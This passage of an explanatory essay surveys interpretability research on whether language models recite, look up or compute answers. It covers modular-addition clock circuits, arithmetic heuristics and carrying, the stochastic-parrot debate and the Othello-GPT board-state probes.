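After the edit, exact recitation of training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while logical reasoning barely declined and sometimes improved. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

The effect on factual accuracy depended on how common the facts were. Accuracy on relations that come up often, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few points, but accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78%. The arithmetic errors were surprisingly specific. In a word problem about sheep in three cities, the original and edited models wrote identical steps and correctly found that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original model then added these to get 260, while the edited one got 220.

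Arithmetic suffered along with recitation in the experiment, but Merullo and colleagues leave open whether the model has memorised sums or calculates them with directions that it uses for little else. A circuit used only for addition would also have low average curvature, because most text contains no sums. The experiment shows that recitation, arithmetic and rare facts all depend on specialised weights, but not that they use those weights in the same way.

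The same edit had a similar effect on an image classifier as on the false sums. The team trained the classifier with random labels on a tenth of its training images. Removing low-curvature components cut the share of those images given the memorised false label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share given the true label from 10.5% to 66.5%. This network too could work out many of the answers that memorisation had been overriding.

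### Tracing answers back to training documents

If a model looks an answer up, the training documents that contain the answer should influence its response more than other documents do. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They gave each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions, then ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each response.

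Influence here means roughly how much more probable the response would become if a document counted for slightly more in training. Retraining the model once per document would be hopelessly expensive, so the researchers estimated it:

influence of x = −∇f · H⁻¹∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) is the direction in the weights that raises the loss on document x fastest, H is the matrix of curvatures, and ∇f is how the log-probability of the response changes with the weights. The formula estimates how extra emphasis on x would move the weights and how that move would change that log-probability.

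For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. In one task, the smaller model solved problems like (7 − 4) × 7. For 13 of the 20 problems, the researchers found documents in the sample that contained answers to individual steps but weren't among the 500 most influential, so the low figures for mathematics weren't simply due to answers missing from the sample.

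The influential documents for mathematical questions tended to show a method. When the models had to find the slope of a line through two points, documents explaining how to do it, in code or formulas, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others with different numbers. Factual questions mostly had no such overlap.

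Ruis and colleagues could search only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents that mattered more. They think this is unlikely, partly because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. The formula can also miss memorisation of very common facts. If thousands of documents contain 3 × 7 = 21, each one may have little influence, even if the model has memorised the product.

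This may explain why arithmetic looks like a general method in this study but so fragile in the curvature study. A model could have learned the general procedure for finding a slope, or for counting sheep, while relying on narrow and perhaps memorised mechanisms for each small calculation. The sheep problem fits this explanation well, since the edited model kept the plan but got the final sum wrong.

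### Which lookup claims survive?

Language models may do a great deal of lookup. They recite long passages, and they couldn't answer factual questions without stored associations. But a model can't be a table of prompts and answers, because the table wouldn't fit in it. Nor can it only give back stored answers, at least in the case of the small model that learned to add from a quarter of one percent of the sums. *Representation in large language models* similarly concludes that lookup certainly drives some of what these models do, but not all of it.

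The looser claim that models match prompts by meaning may well be right about many answers. But finding the meaning is itself a computation, so this claim is compatible with the claim that models compute their answers. It also doesn't support the conclusions that would follow from a literal lookup table, such as that a model will fail whenever the wording is new.

Block also considered a more practical machine, with a fairly small store of conversations and "a bag of tricks" for everything else. This machine is closer than the giant table to what researchers have found, although a method for finding slopes is more than a trick.

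## Does a model that adds numbers use heuristics or an algorithm?

A model that can't store every sum has to compute some of them, either with an algorithm or by combining heuristics, which only favour some answers over others. Addition is useful for telling the two apart because every sum has one right answer and researchers can generate as many sums as they like.

### Adding on a clock face

One of the best-understood networks that add is tiny, and it does an unusual kind of addition. Adding modulo 113 means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The numbers go round like the hours on a clock with 113 hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It ended up getting nearly all the others right too, and they worked out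 how:

1. The network turns each number into positions on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network represents this angle by cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the positions of a and b into the position of their sum:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
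3. For every possible answer c, the output matrices combine these with cos(wc) and sin(wc) to get cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c.
4. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the frequencies the network uses.

Sums of 113 or more need no special step, because a full turn brings an angle back to where it started.

The main network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With only one, some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. For example, here are the scores for the right answer and for an answer that is 8 too high, if all five frequencies have equal weight:

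| Frequency | Right answer | 8 too high |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 can hardly tell the two answers apart, but the total separates them easily.

Ablations support this account. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the logits, the loss rose sharply. When they kept only those five, the loss fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful.

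This network uses an algorithm in the strict sense, because its steps work for all 12,769 inputs. But each frequency on its own is much like a heuristic, because in practice it favours a group of answers without clearly picking one. So even if a network's parts are heuristics, the whole may still be an algorithm.

### Memorising and adding at the same time

The network got every training sum right long before it could do any others. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed generalisation, called grokking, in 2022. Judging by accuracy alone, the network seems to switch suddenly from a lookup table to a general method for addition.

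Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to see what was happening inside. To measure how well the clock method would do alone, they removed everything else from the logits. To measure how well memorisation would do alone, they removed just the five frequencies and tested the network on its training sums. They found three phases:

- For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised, and the five frequencies played no part.
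- From 1,400 to 9,400, the clock method gradually took over on the training sums. The loss on new sums stayed flat throughout.
- From 9,400 to 14,000, the network shed the memorised answers, and its loss on new sums suddenly dropped.

The network therefore had both mechanisms for much of the second phase, so asking whether it had memorised the answers or learned to add would have posed a false dichotomy. *A Toy Model of Universality* describes the memorised answers as noise that hampers the general method until the network removes them. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats the task as a competition between a family of circuits that memorises and one that generalises, and hypothesises that no others matter for the loss.

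The clean-up seems to come from weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It favours whichever circuit can produce the answers with smaller weights, which here is the clock. The networks never grokked without weight decay or something similar. Performance on training sums and new sums improved together, with no delay, when there was enough training data.

Du and colleagues taught their model some false sums, and it learned in the opposite order, first learning to add and later memorising the exceptions. Neither order holds for all training. But a network may fail on new sums even though it already contains most of a general method, or succeed while it still contains many memorised answers.

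### One algorithm or several?

Other networks trained on modular addition seemed to use a different method. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described a "pizza" circuit, which averages the positions of a and b on a circle instead of adding their angles. A pizza circuit can work with constant attention weights, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network relies on attention to help multiply sines and cosines. Zhong and colleagues also found clock and pizza circuits in the same network.

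McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem says that if a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factors, the remainders for those smaller numbers fix the answer. Take 50 + 51 modulo 91, where 91 = 7 × 13:

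- The sum leaves 3 when divided by 7, so the answer is 3, 10, 17 or another number in that series.
- The sum leaves 10 when divided by 13, so the answer is 10, 23, 36 or another number in that series.
- Below 91, only 10 is in both series, and 101 − 91 is indeed 10.

Each remainder leaves several answers open, but together they leave one.

The number 113 is prime, so it has no smaller factors to use, but the frequencies in the table above group numbers in a similar way. A neuron with frequency 14 can barely distinguish the answers c − 8, c and c + 8, much as if it used the remainder after division by 8. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and only the right answer is at the centre of every group.

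They prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, if four frequencies are chosen at random for modulus 113, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer, which scores 4, will beat every other answer by more than 0.4. That helps explain how five frequencies could be enough for Nanda and colleagues' network.

The theory assumes that neurons behave like simple waves. In networks with one to four layers, nearly all first-layer neurons did, and the researchers could replace the neurons of the MLP networks with fitted waves without losing accuracy. Later layers of the transformers needed a more complicated formula. When the modulus was 66, which isn't prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that gave exact groups, as expected from the Chinese remainder theorem.

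Clock and pizza count as one algorithm if the description covers only their shared strategy, and as two if it also specifies which components do the multiplying. No experiment could show that one of these descriptions is right and the other wrong, but experiments can easily show how freezing the attention weights affects each circuit.

An algorithm can also look like a large collection of unrelated tricks if researchers study it with the wrong mathematical tool. Earlier researchers looked for waves in networks that multiply modulo a prime and found nearly all the frequencies in use, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent messiness to the use of waves suited to addition. Multiplication becomes addition if you write each number as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵,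 which is 5. With the numbers ordered by exponent, a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 113 uses only a few frequencies, and its method is again a clock.

### A bag of heuristics

Those networks only do modular arithmetic, whereas a language model learns to add while learning everything else. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) concluded that language models add using neither an algorithm nor a memorised table. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B on prompts such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers small enough to be single tokens.

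The researchers used activation patching to find the components of Llama3-8B that matter for arithmetic. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer there. To test whether this circuit was enough, they replaced everything outside it with its average activity. On a scale where 0 means that every component has its average activity and 1 is the full model, the circuit scored 0.96. Only about 200 neurons, or 1.5%, were needed in each of those later MLPs.

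Most of these neurons follow recognisable rules. On 226 − 68, one is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and another because the result ends in 8. Both raise the logits of matching answers, including 158. A third responds only to the second number, 68, because dividing it by 50 leaves a remainder between 5 and 25, and passes this information to later layers. The team could assign a rule to 91% of the important neurons. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics" and compare it with the many heuristics in a network trained on board-game moves.

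Switching off the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy more on prompts where that heuristic applied. For addition, average accuracy was 56% on those prompts and 86% on others. The remaining accuracy makes sense if several heuristics support each answer. In Pythia-6.9B, the researchers found the same kind of mechanism in checkpoints from early in training onwards, with no sign that it had replaced an earlier one. So the language model did not appear to grok arithmetic as the small networks did.

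The experiments are strong evidence that the important neurons implement partial rules, but weaker evidence that no algorithm is present, since the clock network also adds up partial rules. Nikankin and colleagues point to Llama3-8B's mistakes, which a robust algorithm would not make. They compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, to see whether too few rules covered the wrong ones. On average, more rules covered the wrong ones, but the neurons' total contribution to the correct logit was slightly lower. That could happen because the heuristics are unreliable or because a sound algorithm is running on noisy components.

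### When two rough rules make an exact one

Combining a range rule with a last-digit rule shows that a bag of heuristics may differ little from an algorithm. The two rules above leave three possible answers to 226 − 68 (158, 168 and 178), so other neurons have to determine which is correct. If the range were narrow enough to include only one number ending in 8, the two rules would be sufficient.

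Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain each last digit exactly once. If a model knows that a sum lies between L and L + 9, and that it ends in d, the answer must be

L + ((d − L) mod 10)

Suppose a rough estimate puts 36 + 59 between 88 and 97. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, the sum must also end in 5, and the only such number in that range is 95. Neither rule is an algorithm for addition, but together they give the exact sum whenever the estimate is close enough. If the range runs from 4 below the estimate to 5 above it, the answer is still right when the estimate is off by up to 4 in either direction.

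Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do something like this, estimating the sum roughly and calculating the last digit separately. Lindsey and colleagues found that it calculates the digit using what they call lookup-table features, including one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, which promotes answers ending in 5. In another prompt, where the answer was 1995, they replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, and the model answered 1998. The model also uses these stored digit sums in longer calculations. On "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push it towards saying 9, but signs of a further step also lead it to use the 9 as an intermediate result in calculating 27.

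Haiku combines a small table with a rough estimate. Lookup, heuristics and computation each fairly describe part of this method. The addition method taught in school also relies on memorised sums of single digits, and people usually still consider it an algorithm.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, gave a more unified account of three models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They propose that the models represent a number a as a helix, made of a itself and its position on four dials:

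a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The dial with T = 10 goes round once every ten numbers, so it shows the last digit. To add 36 and 59, a model can add the angles on each dial. On the T = 10 dial, 216° + 324° = 540°, which is the same direction as 180° and stands for the digit 5. On the T = 100 dial, 129.6° + 212.4° = 342°, which stands for 95.

A perfectly accurate hundred dial would be enough for sums below 100, but its neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. The digits on the ten dial are 36° apart, so it tolerates more noise. Reading the rough size from the hundred dial and the last digit from the ten dial is the range-and-digit method again. The T = 2 and T = 5 dials together also determine the last digit, by the Chinese remainder theorem.

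Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by activation patching in GPT-J. Pasting in the complete activity for the correct first number raised the logit of the right answer by 8.34 at the best layer. Pasting in only the helix version raised it by 7.21, and a polynomial version with the same number of terms raised it by 3.09. In their account, MLPs 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. They couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and they acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods the model uses.

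Their neurons also fit the other account. A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 8 is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' terms, but it also reads the ten dial. How much of the answer passes through the helix is still disputed. Nikankin and colleagues regard such wave-like features as only part of the mechanism, and newer evidence suggests that the share varies a lot between models, so the helix describes some much better than others. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) swapped numbers inside Gemma4-12B and Llama3.1-8B. The most wave-like directions accounted for 84% of the effect in Llama but only 23% in Gemma.

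### The same neurons in words and code

The heuristics don't seem to be tied to the look of "226 − 68 =". Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, studied three Llama-3 models and found that many of the same neurons were important whether a calculation appeared in symbols, in a word problem or in Python code. Removing these shared neurons quickly ruined performance in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

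Accuracy still depended heavily on the format. Here is how often the models got multiplication right:

| Model | Symbols | Code | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

Naganna and colleagues took problems that a model solved when they were written as code or words but got wrong when they were written in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from a different circuit.

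Copying these neurons' activity may repair the failed run largely by copying the answer, because the neurons act late in the model, around and after the point where a probe can read the answer. The repair shows that the formats share a final stage, but not that the failed run was close to getting the sum right. The overlap still matters because it means the neurons respond to quantities and not just to a familiar string of symbols.

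The labels were less stable than the neurons. For addition, only 53.9% of the shared neurons received exactly the same heuristic labels in all three formats, though most of the rest had some labels in common.

### Carrying the one

Longer sums usually involve carrying. People add from right to left, so they know each carry before they need it. But a language model that writes its answer one digit at a time starts at the left, where the carry depends on columns it hasn't written yet.

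Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. For each column, they define a carry potential Φ, which is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right divided by 10, plus the sum in the column after that divided by 100, and so on. The true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so for the hundreds column

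Φ = 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding down gives a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 5, so with the carry the first digit of the answer is 6, and the sum is 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model represents Φ as a continuous quantity with some noise, and then rounds it down. With noise ε, the carry it uses is

ĉ = ⌊Φ + ε⌋

This predicts which sums will go wrong. A small error in Φ doesn't change the carry when Φ is 1.51, but at 1.98 a slight overestimate turns a carry of 1 into a carry of 2. In the best fit, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.05, which would make the carry wrong about a third of the time at 1.98 and almost never at 1.51. The error rates followed this pattern fairly well, peaking when Φ was near a whole number, and most wrong digits were off by one.

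The researchers also pushed the model's internal activity along a direction associated with a higher carry. The digit flipped more easily when Φ was near a threshold. In a separate test, they reconstructed each digit from two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry, and got 86.7% of digits right. Replacing the carry probe's estimate with the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the errors came mainly from the carry estimate.

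The formula with the rounding step is exact, which makes it an algorithm, but someone else might call the noisy estimate of Φ a heuristic. Both words describe the same proposed mechanism. Wen and colleagues haven't traced the circuit that computes Φ, so the evidence for their proposal comes mostly from the errors, the probes and the effect of changing the activity.

Multiplication involves much larger carries. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained small transformers to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Putting spaces between the digits raised the best accuracy from 1% to 89%, although they trained only one model without spaces. They suspect that the space before each digit gives the model an extra position that it can use solely to prepare that digit.

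In the successful models, the state at that space encodes the carry as an angle on a ring. For one middle column, the researchers replaced this state with the state from a problem with a different carry. The digit then changed by the right amount in 95 to 100% of cases, as it should if the model uses the carry to compute the digit. The experiment can't distinguish the carry from the column total after adding the carry. The results were also less clear for some other columns. The remaining errors were almost always off by one.

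Satariyan and colleagues see their result as complementing the bag of heuristics, because large language models never trained on a format that gives the carry its own place. Some spaces in the training data can make the difference between 1% and 89% for two models of the same size and design, so it is risky to ask what "transformers" do when they multiply.

### Which sums go wrong, and how?

Some of the disagreement is about the word "algorithm", and choosing a definition wouldn't change any prediction about GPT-J. If an algorithm has to give the right answer every time, GPT-J doesn't have one for sums of two numbers below 100, because it got only 80.5% of them right in Kantamneni and Tegmark's test. If an algorithm only has to be exact when its parts work perfectly, both the clock and the range-and-digit method qualify.

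The proposed mechanisms do differ in the mistakes they would cause. These are some ways of getting 36 + 59 wrong:

| What goes wrong | Likely answer | Sums most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A table has no entry for the sum | Hard to predict | Those missing from training |
| The school method loses a carry | 85 | Those that need a carry |
| The estimate is about ten too low or too high | 85 or 105 | Those that are hard to estimate |
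| The last digit is wrong but still odd | 91, 93, 97 or 99 | Those where the digit calculation is weak |

A single wrong answer may not show how a model adds, since 85 could come from a lost carry or a poor estimate. A large set of errors is more useful. If the model also gives 73 for 31 + 52, that error can't be a lost carry, because the sum doesn't need one.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) used this approach to test whether the noisy carry explains multiplication in small language models, and found that it didn't. For products of two-digit numbers, the best-fitting version of Wen and colleagues' formula predicted Qwen3.5-2B's error rates worse than a flat line. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was odd or even like the true one in 92.7% of cases, against about 44% by chance. This would be expected if a dial with T = 2 kept working while the one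 with T = 5 failed, but nobody has yet confirmed this by looking inside the model. In the highest columns of the longest products, however, most errors were off by one.

The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and did not appear in the Llama and Gemma models tested. The Llama and Gemma models were also much less accurate, which may have hidden the pattern.

Longer numbers also help distinguish the mechanisms. An estimate within 4 of the truth is easy to get for two-digit sums, but for seven-digit sums it would have to be accurate to better than one part in a million. A model that had only a rough estimate and a last digit would therefore start to fail as the numbers grew, even if it were perfect on short ones. A model that works digit by digit with a noisy carry could still work on much longer sums, and its mistakes would cluster where Φ is close to a whole number.

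## Is a language model a stochastic parrot, or does it have a world model?

A network can learn to add from symbols alone, because addition works the same way whatever the numbers count. Most text is about people, places and objects, and researchers have argued for years about whether a network trained on text represents any of those things or only the words for them. Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025) describes a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks a network that learns to predict text well "is learning a world model". People who disagree often call such a network a stochastic parrot.

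"Stochastic parrot" and "world model" each cover several claims, and some claims under one label are compatible with some under the other. For example, a network might keep track of where every character in a story is and still have no intention of communicating anything to the reader.

### The parrot paper

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) used the term "stochastic parrot" in discussing the risks of ever larger language models, such as training data that is biased and too vast for anyone to document. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, wrote it with Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell).

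"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities for how the forms combine, "without any reference to meaning". The paper argues that the generated text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

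The passage is mostly about readers. People make sense of language by guessing what the writer knows and wants, and they do this automatically, even when there is no writer. In one of the paper's examples, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after translation software turned "good morning" in his Facebook post into "attack them". When output is this fluent, readers see no sign that anything has gone wrong.

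Bender, Gebru and colleagues distinguish transformers from older models that counted which words follow which and predicted each word from the few before it, usually five or fewer. Many people nonetheless take "stochastic parrot" to mean that a language model only does this kind of counting. Bender and her colleagues do make a claim about mechanism, which is that no real understanding lies behind the high scores of models like BERT, released by Google in 2018. They had good evidence for this, citing experiments in which the scores collapsed once researchers removed misleading cues from the tests.

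A footnote suggests a test for telling communicative intent from mere steering of a model's output. The test is whether the system, or the organisation deploying it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces, which nobody could determine by looking inside a network.

### The octopus

The argument about meaning comes from an earlier paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020). It imagines two English speakers, A and B, who live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and eventually learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. O then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

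O handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, O can't build one, because he doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to. He replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks for help making a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, O's reply would show A, if A survived, that O doesn't understand the request.

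They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

which contains pairs (e, i) of an expression e and an intention i that someone can use e to convey. To understand e is to recover i. A model trained only on text sees many examples of e and no examples of i, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation.

This argument isn't decisive, because people choose what to write partly based on what is going on around them, so the order of the expressions carries some information about the world. Bender and Koller accept that a model learns "some reflection of meaning", such as which words are similar. Experiments are needed to find out how much else it can recover.

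They also think O could not keep producing sensible replies without learning meaning, because people constantly have new things to say and O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only look up replies, but the networks that learned modular addition went beyond lookup even though they had only symbols to learn from. O, who has never seen a stick, might likewise combine what A and B had said about sticks, knots and animals into useful advice about the bear.

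When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, and they do sums that Bender and Koller expected to defeat any model trained only on text. It is less clear whether this refutes their argument. They say that if translation models trained without any paired translations became as accurate as those trained with them, it might just show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Someone could say the same about giving advice on bears, but then the claim that a model doesn't understand would no longer predict anything it will fail to do.

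"Climbing towards NLU" supports its case with research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't learn German from it, and babies picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from recordings. These studies are good evidence that children need other people to learn a language, but weak evidence about networks, which plainly do learn German grammar from text.

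Bender and Koller make clear that their argument applies only to models trained solely to predict text. They exempt models trained on data that marks how one text relates to another. They also concede that code on the web includes unit tests, which provide "partial grounding" by pairing a program's inputs with its outputs. Developers now go much further by training models on pictures with captions and rewarding them for code that runs correctly. The 2020 argument therefore leaves open what such models can learn.

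### Seven things people mean by "parrot"

People who call a model a stochastic parrot may have any of these claims in mind:

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| It only counts which words follow which | Correct answers where such counts are no help |
| It uses shortcuts that fail on unfamiliar problems | Good results after researchers remove the shortcuts |
| It lacks the internal steps that reasoning needs | Finding those steps, once somebody specifies them |
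| It can't revise its beliefs after training | Correct use of new information in a prompt, if that counts as revising |
| It has no aims of its own | Persistent pursuit of a goal, if that counts as having an aim |
| It can't answer for what it writes | A change in laws or customs, but nothing inside the network |
| It has no inner experience | Nothing that both sides would accept |

Evidence can settle the claims about counting and shortcuts. The transformers that learned to add show that the counting claim is false of transformers in general. The shortcut claim was true of BERT on several tests, and researchers have to check it again for each new model and task.

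People have to agree on terms before they can assess the next three claims. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could use an invented word correctly after reading its definition. Someone who thinks that revising a belief requires changing the weights won't count this as an example, and no further experiment of this kind will change their mind.

The claim that nobody can hold a chatbot responsible for its words would be true even if the chatbot reasoned perfectly, so proving that a network has a world model does not refute it. Nor does the claim tell us whether a chatbot will solve a new problem. Because all seven claims share a name, people can easily lose an argument about one and switch to defending another as if it had been the point all along.

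### What the authors say now

Bender (2026) takes much the same position as before in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, which compares chatbots with ELIZA, a 1966 program that used a few simple rules to turn users' statements into questions. Bender acknowledges that today's models are more complex but holds that at a fundamental level they too are "only manipulating linguistic form". Bender suggests that they model the distribution of words in text rather than reason, and that the people who test them interpret the result as reasoning.

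A language model can be a stochastic parrot and also have a world model. A network that models the distribution of words in detective stories very well might do it partly by working out who committed the crime. It still seems entirely fair for Bender to demand that anyone who claims a capability have a theory of how the system produces its answers and test it severely. Researchers try to do this in experiments where they examine and change a network's internal activity.

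In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) used a short exchange to argue that meaning is not in the text. A wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks whether it is raining. B says yes. A takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, and B objects, "I didn't say that." How far B has committed to giving advice depends on the two people and their situation. If meaning is this kind of commitment, we couldn't determine what B meant from a complete record of B's brain activity alone, or whether a network means anything from a complete record of its activity alone.

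Margaret Mitchell also returned to the subject in 2026, and denied in the title of a post that AI is a stochastic parrot. She reserves the label for language models, not the larger AI systems that companies build around them. She says that training gives a language model statistical representations of text, which it uses to produce likely continuations instead of repeating its training data. So one of the paper's authors thinks that stochastic parrots have learned representations, and it is an open question what those representations stand for.

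The phrase "any model of the world" isn't precise either. *🎯🦜* (Salvaggio, 2026), a line-by-line reading of the 2021 definition, allows that a language model may model a closed world made up of the ways people write, but not the state of our world. Salvaggio thinks giving it a live train timetable makes little difference, because the timetable is just more text. But a passenger who reads the departure board also learns about the train from text, so the argument seems to wrongly imply that the passenger has no model of the state of the world either. Salvaggio finds it hardest to accept that the output reflects no model of the reader, because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers.

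Several writers now think the label "stochastic parrot" is out of date. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) points out that the label described models trained only to predict the next token, which are very different from the ones people use now. In *on flocks*, Salvaggio is hesitant to apply it to agentic systems, in which several model runs work together. These are good reasons to check whether the 2021 definition fits a 2026 system before applying it, but they don't show what mechanism the newer system uses.

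### Grades of world model

"World model" has no agreed definition. The definitions Melanie Mitchell collects mostly describe an internal representation that captures causes, leaves out needless detail and is easy to use for the task at hand. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, proposed ranking models by the questions they can be used to answer. A lookup table gives only its stored answers. A map of the solar system shows which planet is closest to the Sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, also shows where they will be tomorrow. A simulator that includes gravity can show what would happen to the Earth's orbit if the Sun were 5% heavier.

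Experiments on networks suggest a similar ranking by evidence:

| What the network has | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|
| Decodable information | A simple probe can read the state of the domain |
| Information in use | Altering that state changes the output as it should |
| A consistent map | The network treats two routes to the same state alike |
| A model it can run or transfer | It copes with new events, "what if" questions and new tasks |

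A network that encodes information about the world and uses it has a world model in the basic sense, but many people expect much more from a world model. Two people can therefore both have their facts right and still reach opposite conclusions. One may announce a world model after a successful probe and leave readers imagining a simulator, while the other may point out that the network fails on a new task and conclude that it contains only word statistics.

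### A network that plays Othello

Researchers have tested these grades most thoroughly on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white tiles on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's tiles in a line between the new tile and another of the player's tiles, and the trapped tiles change colour. If Black opens at E3, the white tile at E4 lies between E3 and the black tile at E5, so it turns black. One move can change tiles in several directions, which makes it hard to work out the state of the board from a list of moves.

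In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games of Othello. They gave it only lists of moves, such as E3, D3, C5, without the rules or any information about a board. It learned to name a legal next move with an error rate of about 0.01%. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and then tested it on such games. Its error rate was about 0.02%.

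They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only compute a weighted sum of the model's activity, did poorly. Probes with an extra layer reached about 98% accuracy. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, Melanie Mitchell (2025) explains that she was not impressed at first, because a probe that powerful might compute the board state on its own from a record of the moves.

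Li and colleagues had a partial answer. They had also changed the network's activity until the probe read a board with one tile altered, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on that board. The change reduced the average number of errors for the altered board from about 2.7 to about 0.1. This worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network can't have been recalling similar positions from training.

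### Mine and yours

The earlier linear probes failed because the researchers trained them to read the wrong property. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg trained linear probes to read each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty", and these reached 99.5% accuracy.

Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and its point of view alternates with the turns:

| Tile | Point of view | Value in the network |
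|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 (mine) |
| Black | White | −1 (yours) |
| White | Black | −1 (yours) |
| White | White | +1 (mine) |

A black tile has a value of +1 on half the turns and −1 on the other half, so the value alone doesn't determine the tile's colour. To find the colour, a probe has to multiply the value by +1 or −1 depending on whose turn it is, which a linear probe can't do. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probes were probably just translating the network's description into black and white. The network's description is also more convenient for playing, because the same rules then work for both colours.

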